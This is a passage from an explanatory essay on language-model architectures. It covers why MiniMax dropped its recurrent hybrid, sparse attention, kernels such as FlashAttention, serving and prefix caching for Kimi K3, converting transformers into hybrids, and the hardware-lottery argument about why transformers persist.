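Sun gives quality as the main reason. On the standard tests of the time, such as MMLU, the hybrid looked as good as a full transformer. At a larger scale, it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to find one fact and use it to find the next. MiniMax developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match a full transformer on them. But Sun didn't trust those tests to predict performance in still larger models or to reveal other weaknesses.

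Sun's other reasons concern software. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and MiniMax had no good way to combine it with speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens for the main model to check. MiniMax also lacked a way to reuse stored results when many requests begin with the same text. With a KV cache, software can keep the entries for the shared beginning and discard the rest. A recurrent state merges all tokens, so the software must save copies of it at suitable points. Sun expected all these problems to be solvable. Moonshot has since written software that stores and reuses the states of Kimi Delta Attention, and reports that its service reuses stored results for more than 90% of input in coding.

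The published evidence doesn't show how large the quality problem was. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats the finding about multi-hop reasoning but gives no figures for the recurrent hybrid. Its tables compare full attention with a mixture of full and sliding-window attention at M2's scale.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER word counting, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
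| RULER word counting, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English from a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The sliding windows did not affect scores on MMLU or the 32,000-token test, but they lowered scores severely at 128,000 tokens. A developer who tested only up to 32,000 tokens would have missed the problem. The result also suggests that Olmo 3, which uses sliding windows, was a fairly easy baseline for Olmo Hybrid to beat on long texts.

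MiniMax made these mixtures by converting a model that had begun with full attention. Sun writes that the model had already formed its patterns for finding distant information, and that further training could hardly change them. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might do better. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with windows of only 128 tokens in many of its layers. This model beat a version with full attention in every layer on difficult reasoning tests, provided that its heads could leave some of their attention unassigned to any token, as in DeepSeek-V4.

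MiniMax's experience is a good reason to test hybrids on long, many-step tasks, but it is weak evidence against current hybrid designs, because its model used an older recurrent layer and had attention in less than the now usual quarter of its layers. The blogger tscholak, whose team builds hybrids, even argued in *minimax m2* that MiniMax's reasoning strengthened the case for hybrids.

Sun also doubted that efficient attention was the way to reach the same quality with fewer training tokens, and saw it mainly as a way to save computation. Olmo Hybrid's results challenge that view, at least in comparison with sliding-window attention.

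### Do proofs explain the multi-hop problem?

Multi-hop reasoning resembles a chain of lookups, and the proof by Ye and colleagues also covers chains of more than two. A model with L + 1 full-attention layers can complete a chain of L lookups, but a hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers can't always complete it, even with 2^(3L²) linear-attention layers after each of them.

A transformer with L layers of full attention can't complete the chain efficiently either, so the proof leaves open whether a hybrid with just one or two more attention layers would do as well as a full transformer. The limit applies only to unimaginably long texts, and it weakens as the number of attention layers rises. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and say that its practical implications need testing.

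A newer proof comes closer to realistic lengths. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) shows that the capacity of a hybrid with one attention layer and any number of recurrent layers must grow at least with the square root of the text's length. Suppose capacity means the number of heads times their size times the bits per number. An attention layer with 32 heads of 128 sixteen-bit numbers then has a capacity of 65,536. If the constant in the formula is 1, the limit would apply only beyond 65,536², or about 4.3 billion tokens. No current model accepts texts that long, and real hybrids have many attention layers. The proof also covers attention that uses only a few selected tokens, as in K3.1 Pro. As a remedy, the paper proposes letting an attention layer search its stored tokens several times in a row.

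These proofs therefore can't explain why MiniMax's hybrid struggled. The model may have learned the skill poorly, just as recurrent models in other tests recalled far less than their states could hold. The proofs do describe a real weakness, though. They show that some problems need more attention layers, while Merrill and colleagues' result shows that others need recurrent layers. No proof shows which kind of problem matters more in ordinary text.

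### What MiniMax did next

MiniMax kept full attention only until its next generation, M3, for which it developed a form of sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as deliberately simple. The layer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small indexer scores the earlier tokens and ranks each block by its highest-scoring token. The layer then applies ordinary attention to 16 blocks, always including the current one, so it reads at most 2,048 tokens, the same limit as in K3.1 Pro.

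The indexer needs its own training signal, because choosing the top blocks gives no gradient. Lai and colleagues train it to imitate the weights that the main attention assigns. At first both process the whole text, so that the indexer doesn't start by choosing blocks at random.

A mixture of experts with 109 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, performed about equally well on benchmarks with this layer as with grouped-query attention. At a million tokens of context, the sparse version used 1/28 as much computation for attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the saving in computation levels off as texts grow. The sparse layer also keeps every token's keys and values in memory, which a recurrent layer doesn't need to do.

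MiniMax released its latest model, M4, in early December 2026. MiniMax (2026) reports that it has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active, and a context of a million tokens. The Chinese technology site ifanr, in *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), credits sparse attention with helping to lower M4's running costs. Alibaba, which uses recurrent layers in Qwen3.5, has also developed a sparse attention method, introduced in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

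Hybrids therefore also have to compete with more efficient forms of attention, although K3.1 Pro uses both. Moonshot's Kimi Linear test and MiniMax's sparse-attention test each used full attention as the baseline, so they can't show whether a hybrid or a sparse transformer is better. A laboratory choosing between them would want to see both trained on the same data.

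## What does it cost a laboratory to change architecture?

The transformer may have lasted partly because chip makers, programmers and researchers have built so much around it, a situation economists call lock-in. A laboratory that replaces attention needs new low-level code, training software and serving software, and it risks an expensive training run on a less familiar design.

### The hardware lottery

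*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives the best-known version of this argument. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, "and not because the idea is superior".

Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had invented most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks became widely accepted only decades later. Ordinary processors handle one instruction at a time and lose time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

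Software and skills can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules but awkward for writing neural networks.

Hooker worried that specialised chips would make it more expensive to move away from the usual building blocks of deep learning. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. A new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for models that already exist.

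*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers and warns that specialised chips could leave text diffusion models neglected. Text diffusion models are an odd example, because most of them use transformer blocks and so benefit from the same chips.

### Why GPUs favour large matrix multiplications

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves 3n² numbers, including the result. At n = 4,096, that is about 2,700 operations per number. Adding the same matrices takes a third of an operation per number.

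Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but it can move only about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers to or from its main memory in that time. To run at full speed, it therefore has to do almost 600 operations for each number it moves, which large matrix multiplications easily allow.

Training a transformer consists mostly of multiplying matrices by other matrices, because the model processes all positions of a text together. Serrano and colleagues note that successful neural networks have generally used this kind of parallel calculation. A classical recurrent layer multiplies a matrix by one vector at a time, which for a single text gives about two operations per number in the matrix.

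When a transformer generates text, attention loses the hardware advantage it has in training. For each new token, a head with its own keys and values reads all those stored for earlier tokens and does about two operations with each number. The chip spends most of that time waiting for memory. Developers using the same hardware therefore have a reason to shrink the KV cache or replace attention in some layers.

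### Fast kernels

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. The best-known kernel for attention is FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022. Simple attention code writes the full table of scores to main memory and reads it back to apply the softmax. For 8,192 tokens, one head has 67 million scores. At two bytes each, they take 134 megabytes, but the fast memory on a GPU of that time held about 20 megabytes.

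FlashAttention divides the table into tiles that fit into the fast memory, and never stores the whole table. The softmax seems to rule this out, because every weight depends on the total over all tokens. The kernel solves the problem by keeping running totals. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the first tile contains only the first two:

1. The kernel adds e² and e¹, which gives 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and adds up the two value vectors multiplied by 7.39 and 2.72.
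2. For the next tile, it adds e⁰ = 1 to the total and the third value vector to the sum.
3. It divides the sum by the final total, 11.11.

The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as in ordinary softmax. The real kernel also subtracts the largest score so far, to keep the numbers small. FlashAttention made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast without changing what the model computes. Programmers have since rewritten it for newer chips, and it is now in its fourth version.

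A new layer needs its own optimized code to compete with all this work. One example is FlashKDA, a fast implementation of Kimi Delta Attention. According to *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), FlashKDA divides the text into chunks of 16 tokens. One kernel does the work that doesn't depend on the recurrent state and writes six intermediate results per chunk to main memory. A second kernel then goes through the chunks in order and updates the state with small matrix multiplications. A text of a million tokens therefore takes 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million, and each step suits a GPU much better.

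FlashKDA only has code for running a model. Training also needs code for the backward pass, so Siems and colleagues left FlashKDA out of their speed tests. But a laboratory no longer has to write all the code itself. *cuDNN Linear Attention* provides optimised kernels for Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 on Nvidia's chips.

### Training on many chips

The software that splits a large training run across thousands of chips also depends on the architecture. For very long texts, developers use *context parallelism*, which gives each chip one part of the text. The chips exchange keys and values if the model uses attention, but in a recurrent layer the chip with the second part needs the state from the end of the first.

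Modern recurrent layers have linear updates, so each chip can merge all the steps in its part of the text into a single step, and the chips then combine the results. For the example layers in the earlier memory comparison, a chip with 32,768 tokens would have to share 128 MiB of keys and values for the attention layer, compared with about 2 MiB for the recurrent layer's merged step.

The recurrent layer therefore needs much less communication, but only after somebody has written the code. *FlashQLA* (2026) covers context parallelism for Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba's Qwen team had announced its FlashQLA kernels in April 2026, about seven months after it introduced Qwen3-Next, which already used Gated DeltaNet.

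### Serving Kimi K3

Serving software, which runs a finished model for many users at once, can reuse stored results when requests begin with the same text. This is called *prefix caching*, and MiniMax had no way to do it for its hybrid model.

The software has to save copies of the state of Kimi K3's recurrent layers so that later requests can reuse them. Suppose two requests share their first 10,000 tokens and then differ. The second can reuse the state after token 10,000 only if the software saved a copy at that point. If it last saved a copy at token 8,000, the model has to process 2,000 tokens again.

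Saving a copy of the state very often would take too much memory. SGLang, an open-source serving project, puts the state at about 54 megabytes per request on each GPU, and the cache of K3's 24 attention layers at about 27 kilobytes per token. One copy of the state therefore takes about as much space as the cache for 2,000 tokens. Saving a copy every 16 tokens would take about 3.4 terabytes for a million-token text.

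The difference in size also caused a problem in vLLM, another open-source serving program, which stores its caches in blocks. According to its setup page for Kimi K3, vLLM enlarges each attention block to the size of a recurrent state. By SGLang's figures, such a block holds roughly 700 tokens. If vLLM could match only whole blocks, two requests that shared 600 tokens could reuse nothing. Its developers therefore changed the core code so that the unit for matching text no longer depends on the size of a stored state (vLLM, 2026).

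Moonshot did part of this work itself by contributing prefix-caching code to vLLM. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes similar work with Moonshot and Nvidia, and notes that K3 departs from convention "in almost every place a serving stack has assumptions". Both vLLM and SGLang could run K3 on the day Moonshot released its weights.

The next hybrid should take less work to support. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the new prefix caching works for every hybrid with linear attention. LMCache's *Hybrid Attention 模型*, a guide to software that stores and moves caches, describes a method that needs no model-specific transfer code. The guide lists several generations of Qwen hybrids, Kimi Linear, K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. vLLM also reports that its software could run K3.1 Pro on release day, although that model had added sparse attention.

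### The risk of a failed run

An improvement in a small model may disappear at full scale, and several improvements may not work together. The largest training run happens only once, so researchers have to work out from a single result which changes helped. This description comes from Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, as relayed by 凤凰网科技's Chinese column *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026).

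Even a modest chance of failure can cancel a modest gain. Suppose a training run costs $100 million with the old design. A compute multiplier of 1.16, which Moonshot measured for Kimi Linear, would cut that to $86 million. If the new design fails, the laboratory has to start again with the old one. When p is the probability of failure, the expected cost in millions is

86 + 100p

This is below 100 only if p, the risk of failure, is less than 14%. If the laboratory always noticed a failure halfway through training, it could accept a risk of up to about 24%. The calculation leaves out any savings from running the model, which can be far larger than the savings from training it.

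Meta made a cautious choice of this kind for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta chose a standard dense transformer over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. By the rule of six, training the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 120 times as many as GPT-3. But Meta's next generation, Llama 4, released in April 2025, used mixtures of experts.

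Laboratories can reduce the risk of changing architecture by scaling up a new design in stages. Moonshot tested Kimi Delta Attention in a model with 48 billion parameters before using it in K3, which is about 58 times as large.

### Converting a trained transformer

Another way to lower the cost is to turn an existing transformer into a hybrid. Most of its parameters can stay, so the laboratory doesn't have to repeat the main training run. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, describe a method from Fudan University and ByteDance called FlashMorph:

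1. Add a linear-attention layer beside every attention layer, and train it to produce the same output. The original model stays fixed.
2. Choose which attention layers to keep.
3. Train the resulting hybrid to give the same next-token probabilities as the original.
4. Train it further on long texts.

The second step is difficult because the layers affect one another. A model with 28 layers that keeps 7 attention layers has 1,184,040 possible arrangements. FlashMorph therefore mixes the two outputs in each layer l:

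output = αₗ × attention + (1 − αₗ) × linear attention

Every α starts at 1. Training adjusts only these 28 numbers, on long texts with random passkeys hidden in them. It minimises the difference from the original model plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of all α, so a layer can keep a high α only if switching it to linear attention would noticeably change the model's answers. The 7 layers with the highest values keep their original attention.

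For Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this choice took 2.1 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,560 for an earlier method that searched over many arrangements. The finished hybrid processed a prompt of 256,000 tokens 2.8 times as fast as the original model.

In *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues corrected a weakness in this method. The mixed layers can compensate for each other in ways that the final hybrid can't, because each of its layers has only one kind of attention. The newer method samples complete hybrids and lets their parameters adapt while it compares them. The table shows its results for Qwen3-1.7B with Gated DeltaNet.

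| Test | Original | Evenly spaced attention | FlashMorph | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (long texts) | 87.7 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 74.5 |
| Variable tracking, a part of RULER | 95.7 | 63.3 | 66.8 | 58.8 |
| LongBench (long texts) | 32.4 | 31.1 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Recall from documents | 53.7 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 52.3 |

The best hybrid matches the original on LongBench but scores 13 points lower on RULER. It does especially badly at variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments. This is similar to the multi-hop reasoning that MiniMax's hybrid did poorly on. Keeping attention in half of the layers raises the RULER score only to 80.7.

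Converting a trained transformer is therefore a cheap way to get a faster model, but it can reduce quality. It is also a poor measure of the hybrid design, since hybrids trained from scratch have matched or beaten transformers on tests of quality. Conversion works only for designs that can reuse most of a transformer's parameters.

### AI models that write kernels

AI models have begun to take over the work of writing fast code. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of AI agents started from a copy of vLLM's hand-written kernel for running Kimi Delta Attention on AMD chips and made it three times as fast at processing prompts. Their kernel was 7.3 times as fast as the one in Flash Linear Attention, a common open library. This was a single run, and it began with code that was already good.

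Kimi reports that an early version of Moonshot's K3 model did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in K3's development.

These speed-ups are far larger than the factor of 1.2 at which Liu and colleagues' search rejected slow designs. A search would give unfamiliar designs a fairer chance if an AI model first optimised each candidate's code.

### Why agents raise the reward

Agents make more efficient attention more valuable because they work with very long texts. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and adds every result to its context. If it takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the context reaches 400,000 tokens. The model receives the whole context again at every step, so the inputs add up to 40.2 million tokens.

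Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens for K3, or $0.30 if the tokens are already in its cache. Prefix caching cuts the input cost of this task from about $121 to about $13, because only the 400,000 new tokens are charged at the full price. Moonshot therefore had to support prefix caching.

Memory also limits how many agents one machine can serve. SGLang estimates that a request of a million tokens would take about 105 gigabytes on each GPU if all 93 layers of K3 used latent attention. With latent attention in only 24 layers, it takes about 27 gigabytes. A GPU with 200 gigabytes free could therefore hold seven such requests instead of one. After paying once for new kernels and serving code, a laboratory saves memory on every long request.

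### Does lock-in explain the transformer's survival?

Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and Yandex all use recurrent layers in large models, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have rebuilt their attention layers. These recent changes count against the strong form of the lock-in explanation, which predicts that better designs stay unused because switching costs too much.

Yandex replaced one recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, with another, Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot had introduced only about a year earlier. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the change improved scores by about 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 5 points on MMLU-Pro. Yandex would hardly have changed layers for gains of that size if it had found switching prohibitively expensive.

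The evidence better fits a weaker explanation, in which switching costs influence which designs get a chance but don't stop all change. The new recurrent layers keep the block's overall structure and do much of their computation as matrix multiplications. MiniMax cited missing software as one reason it returned to full attention. In 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Rohan Anil, formerly one of the leaders of pre-training for Google's Gemini, argues that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware.

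Laboratories rarely run large tests of designs that suit GPUs badly, so the absence of these designs from leading models is weak evidence that they are worse. Hooker acknowledges that the argument is hard to test because nobody can find out how an idea would have done on different hardware.

The transformer replaced the LSTM only partly because attention suits parallel hardware. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by number of operations, which doesn't depend on how quickly a chip performs them, the transformer still came out well ahead.

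Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which would help create a market for them. AI models may make this easier. In a 48-hour test, K3 designed a chip for a tiny model with K3's own architecture, and the chip produced more than 8,700 tokens per second in simulation. Nobody appears to have manufactured the chip, and cheaper design does not reduce the cost of a factory.

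### Bets on new designs

Some of the people who know the transformer best are now working on what might follow it. In June 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion less than two years earlier to bring back him and a team of researchers, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced that Shazeer would lead architecture research, according to 凤凰网科技.

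OpenAI isn't betting only on a replacement. 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, reports that Shazeer's job covers both new architectures and further development of the transformer.

Anil and Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, have founded a company called Core Automation to build a model that keeps learning after its release. According to 机器之心, their new architecture doesn't have to abandon the transformer completely. Anil also wants models to do more steps of computation before each token, instead of writing out long chains of reasoning. The company has put its specialists in architecture, training methods and computer systems on one team so that they can develop a design and its kernels together.

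These investments show that experienced researchers expect worthwhile gains from changing the architecture, but they aren't evidence that a better design exists. If OpenAI finds one, outsiders may not learn of it for some time, because the company no longer publishes the architectures of its leading models.
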